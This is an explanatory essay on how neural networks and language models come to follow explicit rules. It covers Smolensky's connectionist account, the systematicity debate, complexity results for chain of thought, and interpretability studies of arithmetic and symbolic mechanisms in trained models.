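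People get around this by checking. They write down intermediate results, reread them, ask someone else, and in mathematics can now run the argument through a proof checker. A network can do the same with its chain of thought, and its steps may also be more exact than a person's to begin with, because weighted sums and thresholds are enough to compute "and" and "or". How exact a trained network's steps are has to be measured on that network, since p can't be worked out from Carroll's regress or from an experiment on students.

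## How a pattern-processing network can follow explicit rules

A language model computes every token by pattern processing, yet it usually follows an explicit rule such as "answer only in French." In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out how a network could follow such rules without a separate part that reads them and applies them by logic. His proposal was a design, because no network of the time used language well enough to try it.

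### The rule interpreter and the intuitive processor

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) begins with knowledge that people write down, such as the laws of physics or the rules of an organisation. Connectionism is an older name for the study of the mind through neural networks. Written rules are useful because different people can apply them and check each other's results, and because a novice can use them with almost no experience of the subject. Smolensky compares a person reading and carrying out such a rule to a machine running a program, and he calls this process the rule interpreter. An ordinary computer follows the same kind of instruction faster and without slips.

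People don't consult rules for most of what they do, such as recognising a friend's face or finishing a sentence in their own language. Smolensky calls the process behind such skilled behaviour the intuitive processor.

Cognitive scientists had usually assumed that the intuitive processor also follows explicit rules, but too fast for anyone to notice. Smolensky rejects this assumption for three reasons: programs based on it had proved brittle, experts could not put much of what they knew into rules, and researchers had learned almost nothing from it about how brains represent knowledge. He presents these as reasons to try another approach and doesn't claim that they refute the older view. In his alternative, the intuitive processor is a neural network. Its knowledge is in its weights, and a concept such as "refund" corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes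 part in many other patterns.

Smolensky builds the interpreter for stated rules out of the intuitive processor itself, rather than attaching a conventional logic program to the network. He doubts that an attached program would explain much, because it would leave open how the two parts communicate, how practice moves a task from one to the other, and why people who know the rules of logic still make mistakes with them.

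### One rule, from storage to habit

Suppose a company gives the system that answers its customers' emails a rule: "if a refund exceeds $500, ask a person first". Smolensky's account covers any rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that". For the refund rule it goes as follows:

1. The system reads the sentence and represents it as a pattern of activity. Ordinary learning then adjusts the weights so that the network can recreate this pattern later. The network has no list of rules to look through. It has only a tendency to produce this pattern under the right conditions.
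2. A customer writes to ask for $640 back for a broken dishwasher. Understanding the message produces activity for "refund" and for a large sum of money, and this activity is also part of the stored pattern.
3. Memory completes the rest. Network memories retrieve by content, so part of a stored pattern tends to bring back the whole, much as a few notes can bring back a tune. Here the missing part is "ask a person first".
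4. The system's language ability turns those words into an act, such as a message to a manager. This is the ability it would use to understand any request, and Smolensky counts it as intuitive because fluent speakers don't consult rules to understand what they hear.
5. Each refund that the system handles this way also serves as a training example. Learning gradually builds weights that lead directly from a large refund to a message to the manager. Eventually the response is ready before the slower process has recalled the rule, and the system no longer needs the rule.

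Carroll's regress doesn't arise here, because the network's weights make it complete the pattern without a further sentence telling it to.

A current language model fits this account fairly well, with two differences. First, the company's rule would normally be in the model's input, not in its weights. Smolensky allowed for this, saying that the rules may be in memory or on paper. Attention retrieves the rule by comparing the vectors for the dishwasher message with those for the earlier text and drawing most on whatever matches best. Second, developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while customers are using it, so practice takes place during training. That training may have included a great deal of practice on refunds at other companies with other rules.

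### Choosing the rule is intuitive

In Smolensky's words, "the process of rule selection is intuitive!" The network retrieves the stored rule that best matches the situation, and can do so even when no rule matches well. He lists this as an advantage over ordinary programs, and it often is.

An ordinary program would implement the refund rule by comparing a number in a database with 500. It would catch every refund of $500.01 and ignore every refund of $500. But a customer might claim $200 for each of three faulty heaters in separate emails, or ask the company to "make this right" and attach a receipt for $900. The program would catch these cases only if a programmer had thought of them. A network can catch them because they resemble large refunds.

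Retrieval by resemblance can fail even when it is clear whether the rule applies. If the amount appears only once, deep in a long, friendly message about something else, the system may not retrieve the rule. It may also retrieve the rule wrongly, for a customer who wants to pay $600. A system can therefore repeat the rule exactly, apply it correctly whenever it retrieves it, and still approve a $640 refund on its own. Ryle's chess player, who has memorised every maxim but doesn't think of the right one in time, has the same problem. Asking the system what its refund policy is tests only whether it has the rule. To find out whether the system will follow the rule, the company has to test it on refund requests, including some that share few words with the rule.

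Smolensky's account implies that practice can keep people following an old rule after it changes, though he doesn't discuss this. Suppose the company lowers the limit to $300. A clerk who reads the rule each time will adjust at once, but one who has handled a thousand refunds under the old limit may keep approving $400 refunds out of habit, while sincerely telling anyone who asks that the limit is $300.

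### Two kinds of knowledge

Smolensky calls the knowledge in stored rules S-knowledge and the knowledge behind skilled performance P-knowledge. The letters match "serial" and "parallel". The network's weights hold both kinds. A rule in S-knowledge is essentially the same in every context, and the system retrieves and applies one rule at a time. P-knowledge consists of weights that combine thousands of constraints at once, and each weight's contribution depends on the context.

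A person learning French may have memorised one rule about where adjectives go and another about how they agree with nouns, and has to apply them one at a time. A fluent speaker satisfies both at once, along with everything else that makes a French sentence sound right. Memorising the rules takes minutes, but becoming fluent takes years because the learner has to encounter each constraint in many different combinations with the others.

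P-knowledge can also change in ways that would be strange for a stored rule. Small children often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". If a child had stored the rule "the past tense of *go* is *went*", learning the word "walked" should not disturb it. Smolensky explains the lapse with a 1986 network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned English past tenses. A young child knows few verbs, many of them irregular, and fairly weak connections are enough to produce "went". As the child learns many regular verbs, strong connections that add "-ed" form and outweigh the weak ones. The child says "went" again only after enough practice to build new connections that cancel the "-ed" for this verb.

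Similarly, training a model on a new task, even one unrelated to refunds, might weaken its habit of asking a manager about large refunds. Keeping the rule as text in the input gives some protection because training can't alter the text, though it can still alter the weights the model uses to read the rule and act on it. S-knowledge always depends on P-knowledge, because a system must be fluent in a language before it can use a rule written in that language.

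Smolensky's limit of one rule at a time may not apply to transformers. He bases it on people's inability to follow more than one spoken instruction at once, not on the architecture of networks in general. He suggests that a pianist, who reads several notes together, might apply several musical rules together. Attention can draw on many earlier passages in one forward pass, so a model could in principle respond to the refund rule and a politeness rule at the same time.

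### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected to this approach in 1988. They pointed out that people's mental abilities come in families. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that networks, unlike symbols, don't explain it.

In a symbolic system, the expression "John loves Mary" contains a symbol for John and a symbol for Mary. Either symbol can go in either position, so a system that can build "John loves Mary" can also build "Mary loves John". Similarly, a single rule can infer A from any statement of the form "A and B". In a simple network with one unit for each statement, a designer can connect the unit for "A and B" to the unit for "A", so that activity in the first produces activity in the second. But inferring "C" from "C and D" needs a separate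 connection. A network might have all the right connections, but its architecture doesn't require them, so the architecture can't explain why people never seem able to make one such inference but not another.

One possible repair is to represent a sentence as a set of active features, such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved". This works for a single sentence, but if the network also has to represent that Bill loves Sally, the features for two lovers and two loved ones are active together, and nothing records who loves whom. The network lacks variable binding, which means representing a role separately from whatever fills it, so that one operation works for any filler. The refund rule needs variable binding too. A system that only detects mentions of money, a purchase and a refund can't distinguish a message about a $640 order with a $40 refund from one about a $40 deposit and a $640 refund,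 even though the rule applies to only one of them.

A network's units and connections can carry out operations on symbols exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network would be a "mere implementation" of a symbolic machine, and that a psychologist could ignore it just as a programmer can ignore the transistors in a computer.

Smolensky replies that the argument works only against networks with one unit per concept or statement. When concepts are patterns across many units, the patterns can have parts. His example comes from a 1984 debate, in which Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky does this with some made-up features and is left with a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, a flat top and curved sides, touching porcelain. This represents coffee only as it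 is in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different remainder. Because these remainders resemble one another, the network can treat them in roughly the same way, whereas a symbolic system would use an identical symbol for coffee each time.

Smolensky argues in reply that the intuitive processor can be described only approximately in terms of everyday concepts such as coffee or refunds, and that exact laws exist only for the activity of individual units. By contrast, when a computer runs a program, the program exactly describes what the computer does at that level. He compares symbolic accounts to classical mechanics, which describes large objects very well although quantum mechanics is the accurate theory. If he is right, a network is more than an implementation of a symbolic program, because the program would not match some of the network's behaviour.

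The reply shows that a network's representations can have parts. It doesn't show that they will have the parts that systematic reasoning needs, and Smolensky himself says that representing complex structures involves many difficult problems. Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to have been right that the architecture doesn't guarantee systematic reasoning, so a network has it only if training produces it. But training may well do so, and researchers have since found mechanisms inside language models that bind roles to fillers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given mechanism is exact or approximate. An exact mechanism for the refund rule would give the same result whether the customer was angry or polite, and whether the refund was for a dishwasher or a funeral. On Smolensky's view, we would expect such details to change the result slightly.

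### Pencil and paper

Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton had already proposed in 1986 how people's inexact minds can produce exact results, using multiplication as their example. Few people can look at 47 × 86 and see the answer, but most can work it out on paper. They recall that 7 × 6 is 42, write the 2 and carry the 4. Then they recall that 4 × 6 is 24, add the 4 and write 28, which gives 282. The second row gives 3,760 in the same way, and the two rows add up to 4,042. A practised person just sees the answer to each step, writes it down, and looks at the page again for the next step, so they don't have to keep the rest of the problem in their head.

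On this view, formal reasoning requires good pattern recognition, a notation that breaks a hard problem into easy ones, and a place to write, but not a logical part of the brain. Rumelhart and colleagues added that people can learn to imagine the page and do short calculations in their heads by the same method.

A chain of thought is the modern form of this, with the model's own text as the paper. One difference is that a person can cross things out, while a language model normally only adds to the end of its text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) takes two earlier findings as evidence that the form of the chain matters at least as much as the information in the prompt's worked examples. Models improve when the only instruction is "let's think step by step", and they can improve even when the worked examples contain mistakes. The mathematics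 of computation offers an explanation.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers to process them in. This makes it harder to solve problems where each step depends on the one before. For example, a transformer might be given five cards in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the instructions one at a time, but a single forward pass can't do that if there are more instructions than layers.

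William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits made of "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Rearranging five cards is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve the card problem for lists of every length in a single pass.

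They also proved a version in terms of logic, which *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises: first-order logic with majority quantifiers is an upper bound on what the same transformers can compute. First-order logic has statements such as "every position in the input has property F", and majority quantifiers add "most positions have property F". For any such transformer and any yes-or-no question, some formula in this logic is true of exactly the inputs to which the transformer answers yes. A single forward pass, the most intuitive thing a language model does, therefore has an exact description in formal logic. This is consistent with Smolensky's claim, because he denied only that an exact description exists in terms of everyday concepts. The formula would be about positions and bits, and it could be far too long for anyone to read. It would also describe the transformer's behaviour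 from outside, and the transformer need not follow it as a set of instructions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked how much intermediate tokens add. The answer depends on how many the transformer may write before it answers:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
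| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cards, but nothing beyond the "context-sensitive" languages |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

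A number of tokens logarithmic in the input length n probably helps little. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, that is too few to decide whether a route exists between two places in a city of one-way streets. About n² tokens are enough.

The proofs behind the last two rows describe a transformer that writes its intermediate results as tokens, much as Rumelhart and colleagues described people writing theirs on paper. To solve the card problem, it writes the order of the cards after each instruction. Each forward pass reads the latest order, uses attention to find the next instruction, looks up the resulting order and writes it. To imitate a general-purpose computer, the transformer writes one token for each step, recording what the step changed. To read a memory location, it uses attention to find the most recent token that recorded a change there. The result is written TIME(t(n))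 ⊆ CoT(t(n)), which means that t(n) tokens are enough for anything that a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, can do in t(n) steps.

So a system whose every step is pattern processing can carry out any efficient formal procedure, as long as it can write the steps down. This answers an objection in principle, but we learn much less from it about real models. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. More importantly, the theorems are about what some set of weights can express, and training may never find those weights. A trained model may therefore lack the abilities the theorems prove possible, though the limits still apply to it, because a network can't learn what no weights can express.

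The theorem's limit doesn't explain why the models of 2022 were bad at multiplication, because circuits in TC⁰ can multiply numbers of any length. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that year that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers. He quotes the remark in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and admits that he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years.

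The limits rest partly on conjecture. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity (2025) that nobody can prove that NEXP, a class of enormously harder problems, lies outside TC⁰ if each input length can have its own circuit, which he thinks is the right assumption for networks with learned weights. He explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the machine-checked proof in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, provides no technique for such questions. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he adds that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". Theorists would be astonished if TC⁰ contained everything in P, but they have been wrong before about what networks can do.

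### Erasing the chain

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that some transformer can use a chain of thought to solve a given problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asks how well trained transformers can do without the contents of their chain. Erasing the chain, or replacing it with filler, leaves the model with a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy can't exceed the best that a TC⁰ circuit can achieve, which the paper calls the task's ceiling. Under standard conjectures, the ceiling for some tasks is no better than guessing.

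They tested this on a version of the card problem, with 60 possible final orders and lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Small transformers that had learned to write out the order after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these intermediate orders before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Transformers that had learned to answer directly did well on short lists and failed on long ones. Adding layers raised the length at which they failed.

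The researchers also tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on problems from MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models depend on their chains, but nobody knows how well a model trained to answer at once could do on these problems. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The order of the reasoning may still matter, because the model had written the chain in order before the shuffle and could then read the answer from an intact sentence.

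The theorem also applies to a chain of thought that no person can understand or that misrepresents why the model prefers an answer, because the theorem requires only that the text carry information from one pass to the next.

### Fifty steps at 90 per cent

A longer chain also gives errors more chances to occur. If each intuitive step is right 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, a chain of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

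Smolensky had an idea for this too. He imagined a network writing a mathematical proof, with the intuitive processor suggesting steps and the rule interpreter verifying them. Suppose a checker accepts every right step and rejects 95 per cent of wrong ones, and the network tries again after each rejection. On any attempt, the network produces a right step that the checker accepts with probability 0.9, and a wrong step that the checker accepts with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability that an accepted step is right is therefore

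0.9 / (0.9 + 0.005) ≈ 0.9945

and 0.9945⁵⁰ is about 0.76. The chain now succeeds 76 per cent of the time. It costs very little, since the network needs about 55 attempts to get 50 accepted steps. Even if the checker also rejected a tenth of the right steps, the figure would be about 74 per cent, with more retries.

The result depends heavily on how good the checker is. If it catches only half of the wrong steps, the chain succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. It also depends on independence, which is rarely realistic, and the error can go in either direction. Some ways to average 90 per cent per step are:

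- The network gets every step right on nine problems out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth. It then succeeds 90 per cent of the time with no checker at all.
- Forty of the 50 steps are certain and ten are coin flips. Without a checker the chain succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time, and with the 95 per cent checker about 61 per cent.
- Forty-five steps are certain, and the network always gets the other five wrong. Retrying is then worse than useless, because the checker will eventually let a wrong step through. The chain never succeeds, and a limit on retries would at least turn a wrong answer into a report of failure.

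The checker may also make the same mistakes as the network. In Smolensky's design they are the same network, since he builds the rule interpreter out of the intuitive processor. If the network produces a wrong step, it may well accept that step when it checks its work. The experiments by Trouche and Mercier suggest that people have the same problem with their own arguments.

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem, because its rules don't depend on how plausible the network rates a step. The network may still fail to find a proof, or may prove a formal statement that isn't the one people cared about. Unlike in the simple formula, many errors in real chains do no lasting damage. A mathematician can spend a week on a wrong approach and drop it without harming the final proof.

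Unlike proofs, most instructions include steps that ordinary software can't reliably check. A few lines of code can check whether an amount exceeds $500, and a sensible company would have its payment system do this regardless of the model's output. But no such program can reliably tell whether an angry email about a dishwasher asks for a refund, so the company has to rely on the network or a person for that step.

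## What has been found inside trained networks

A company could trust its refund rule more if it knew that the network kept the order amount and the refund amount strictly apart, whatever the customer had bought. Proofs about what a transformer could do with some set of weights can't show this, so someone has to examine the particular network. Researchers have examined networks on a number of small tasks, mostly arithmetic and simple patterns, and found mechanisms ranging from an exact rule to a large collection of rough ones.

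### Telling a rule from a set of heuristics

A mechanism is like logic if it binds variables, meaning that it works equally well on anything that fills a role such as "first item", including things that never filled that role in training. The network also has to use the mechanism. If changing activity that seems to represent "first item" doesn't change the answer, the network didn't use that activity to produce it.

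A heuristic covers only some cases. A network might have one detector that responds to even numbers and another that responds to results between 150 and 180, each raising the scores of a few answers. Hundreds of detectors together can produce the right answer nearly all the time. But no single operation covers every input, so accuracy on familiar inputs is weaker evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

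Watching a network's activity is rarely enough to tell which of these it has. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), discusses two common ways of watching. A linear probe, a simple statistical test for whether a layer's activity contains some piece of information, shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. A map of attention shows which earlier tokens the network draws on, but not what information it takes from them or whether the answer depends on that information.

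Interventions give better evidence. In an ablation, the researcher switches off part of the network, for example by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and sees what the network can no longer do. Removing almost any part may do general damage, which can make an ablation misleading, so careful researchers also remove other parts for comparison. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, records one part's activity in one run, and writes it over the same part's activity in the other. If the patch replaces the activity for "first item" with that for "second item", the answer should change to the second item. A patching test is harder to pass by accident because the researcher predicts a specific new answer.

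### Addition on a circle

The most rule-like mechanism comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

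The researchers then worked out what the weights compute. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, so that each number is an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The network uses five such circles. On each one, going from a number to the next moves k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. With w = 2πk/113, the network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles by an identity from school trigonometry:

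cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It does the same for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum, over the five circles, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is when c is the correct answer.

For 60 + 70 and the answer 17, a + b − c is 113. That is a whole number of turns on every circle, so the score is 5. For the answer 18 the five cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. One circle would not be enough. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are almost in the same place, so 25 gets 0.998 there. The other circles separate them and bring the total for 25 down to 1.4. The best wrong answers, 1 and 33, reach about 2.6. (These totals give each circle equal weight, which is only roughly true of the trained network.)

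The computation uses continuous values, and the network only approximates the identity. For k = 14, the product of cosines has a weight of 44.6 and the product of sines has a weight of 43.6, when the two should be equal. The network outputs the answer with the highest score, and the gap between 5 and 2.6 is wide enough that these errors don't change which answer that is. Approximate parts can therefore carry out an exact rule if a final step rounds off their errors.

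The interventions support this account unusually well. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

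Still, the network passes only part of the test for logic. It applies one operation to every pair of its 113 numbers, but it couldn't apply that operation to a new number until training gave that number its own place on the circles. The task doesn't test variable binding, because a + b equals b + a and the network never needs to record which number came first.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that answers sums with images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which different training settings produced different circuits for modular addition, so correct sums don't show which circuit a network has.

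### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave the models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced some of the models' internal activity with activity from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

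Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as being even. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 is raised by all three, so together they could produce that answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the neurons contribute independently and in no particular order.

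They tested this account by ablation, switching off all the neurons of one type. This lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on the sums that the type should help with, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons of several relevant types did much more damage than switching off the same number of irrelevant ones. The model's mistakes also fit the account. When it got a sum wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on sums it got right. For instance, a neuron for even numbers may respond to most of them but not to 226.

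The difference from modular addition is smaller than the name suggests, because each of the five circles is also unreliable on its own, like the one that confuses 17 with 25. The small network is still more rule-like, because a single formula gives every circle's contribution to every sum, while no formula predicts the gaps in Llama3-8B's neurons.

Some of the untidiness may also come from the analysis. The researchers chose the types of heuristic by eye, and counted a neuron as an example of a type if its activity overlapped with it by more than 60 per cent. They acknowledge that this method may impose human categories on a model. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, which leaves no separate digits to carry. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

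Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a heuristic estimate, near 92, with an exact table that fixes the last digit as 5, which gives 95. If the estimate slipped to 89, the model would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so a wrong answer might not show which method produced it.

The last-digit table is more general than a typical heuristic. Lindsey and colleagues found its entry for 6 and 9 active in a list of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 was likely to last about 39 minutes and so end at minute 45. It was also active in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. The model can also use the result of a small sum in more than one way. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of "9" but also feed a later step that leads to "27". When there are signs that the expression continues,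 the model favours the later step.

The researchers also traced the answer that Haiku claimed to have reached by carrying the 1. They found the same kinds of features as in the bare sum, which suggests that Haiku had not switched to the school method for that conversation. A model's account of its own steps can be accurate. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. Nobody could have told which of the two accounts was accurate just by reading them.

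In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain that their tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the model that treats attention patterns as given. The diagram therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it came from that token rather than a different one. To find out how a model binds variables, picking the right filler for each role, researchers have to study attention itself.

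### Roles and fillers in Llama3-70B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B on patterns of arbitrary words. Under one rule the third word repeats the first, so the prompt "lamp, river, lamp; cloud, fork, cloud; stone, paper" should be completed with "stone". Under the other rule the third word repeats the second, as in "lamp, river, river". The researchers drew the words at random, so knowing what usually goes with "stone" doesn't help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

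The researchers attribute this to three groups of attention heads, the units that carry out attention:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the two before it. They pass on the position of the matching word rather than the word itself. For "lamp, river, lamp" the output amounts to "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern of roles. An ordinary induction head continues a pattern of words, so that after "Aunt Sally" and then "Aunt" it favours "Sally". The symbolic version finds that both examples ended with "same as the first" and predicts that role again.
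3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, turn the role back into a word by fetching whatever fills it in the unfinished example, here "stone".

The most convincing test used a pair of prompts. One contains examples like "lamp, river, lamp" and ends with "stone, paper". The other contains examples like "river, lamp, lamp" and ends with "paper, stone". Corresponding examples in the two prompts end in the same word, and the correct answer to both prompts is "stone". If an attention head carried only that word or that answer, copying its activity from one prompt to the other should make no difference. If it carries a role, such as "same as the second", copying that role into the prompt that ends with "stone, paper" should make the model favour "paper", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. Yang and colleagues found a small number of heads in the early and middle layers that had this effect.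 To test the late layers, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words, and found heads that carried the word itself.

They also removed heads from each of the three groups, starting with those that had the strongest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the least involved heads in the same layers to do the same damage. The symbolic induction heads were distinct from ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two kinds of behaviour hardly correlated across heads (r = 0.13).

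This is good evidence of variable binding, because the same heads handle words that the researchers picked at random. But the task was narrow, with only two rules, so the model could manage by switching between "copy the first" and "copy the second", which is much less than a logical language with any number of variables. The patching tests used 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain why it got 5 per cent wrong when a short program would get none wrong.

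In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the circuit's three stages in three families of models and copied activity between runs with different numbers of examples, a method called patching. With no examples in the prompt, a model can't know which rule to follow, and accuracy was 1 per cent. Patching raised it to 56 per cent. With one example, patching raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. In another version of the work, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, patches to the induction stage also worked between prompts that had no words in common, as they should if the activity stands for a role.

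### Varied training data and the growth of roles

Llama3-70B had no built-in symbols, so something in its training or architecture must have produced these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same two rules and varied the data and the architecture separately.

They measured how far each network relied on roles with a kind of patch. They averaged the network's activity at the last word of many examples of one rule, did the same for the other rule, and used the difference to swap the rule in new prompts without changing any words. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires. It depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

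| Feature of the training data | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 words |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Share of words tied to one role | About 0% when all are | 98% when none are |

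To explain the last row, suppose that "lamp" and half of the other words only ever fill the role of A, and the rest only ever fill the role of B. A network can then identify the rule from the last word of an example without comparing it with any other word. Networks trained on such data did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the two groups, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed, presumably because memorising the roles of thousands of words is harder than learning to compare them.

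An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this difference, and it could miss a similar one in how a model handles stated instructions. A model that has only seen customers ask for refunds and companies pay them may not distinguish "who pays" from "the company". It could then handle every familiar case correctly but get the roles wrong when a supplier owes the company money.

More training sometimes fixed the problem. With 50 or 100 words, the networks first learned a statistical shortcut that worked, and the flip rate rose only long after their accuracy had levelled off. Greater size did not help with 50 words. A tiny two-layer network had a flip rate of 96 per cent by the time it had learned the task, while a twelve-layer network with about 160 times as many weights had a flip rate of 0. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic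 abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

Architecture mattered little. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at 90 per cent or more. A plain network without attention reached 100 per cent, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. They got similar results when networks had to match names with descriptions, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall".

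However, these networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They developed symbol abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the transformers kept the two candidate words in separate parts of their activity and, depending on the rule, rotated one or the other into the part that determines the output. Nobody yet knows how the network without attention solves the task. The study therefore explains more about how a network comes to represent roles than about the full circuit in a large model.

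### Whether the two traditions are reconciled

Yang and colleagues suggest that their results point towards resolving the old dispute between the logic-inspired and brain-inspired traditions. On their account, networks can reason abstractly without built-in symbols, as the brain-inspired side hoped, but they do it by developing something like symbols, which the logic-inspired side had said abstract reasoning needs.

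*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes a broader case for a middle position. It finds that the internal activity of many models has the structure of a "tensor product representation", a scheme that Smolensky proposed in 1990, after a further linear transformation. The scheme gives each role and each filler a vector, multiplies each filler by its role, and adds the products:

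T = John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. "Mary loves John" produces a different table, so the scheme records who loves whom. To find the lover, the network multiplies the table by the vector for "lover". If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the result is exactly the vector for John. If they overlap slightly, with a product of 0.1, the result is

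John + 0.1 × Mary

That is close to John, but the error depends on who the other person is, so content affects an operation that should depend only on form.

The paper concludes that networks implement symbol systems "approximately rather than precisely", which agrees with Smolensky's view that symbolic descriptions of a network are approximate. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of imprecision in their abstraction and induction heads, whose output mostly reflected roles but also contained some information about the particular words. They suggest this might explain some content effects in language models, though they did not test it.

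How much the leak matters depends on whether a later step removes it. In modular addition, choosing the highest score removes the errors. A language model does something similar whenever it writes a token, because the written token "John" contains no trace of Mary. Writing out intermediate steps may therefore make reasoning more exact as well as longer. Within a single forward pass, small errors can carry over from layer to layer unless the network has learned to remove them.

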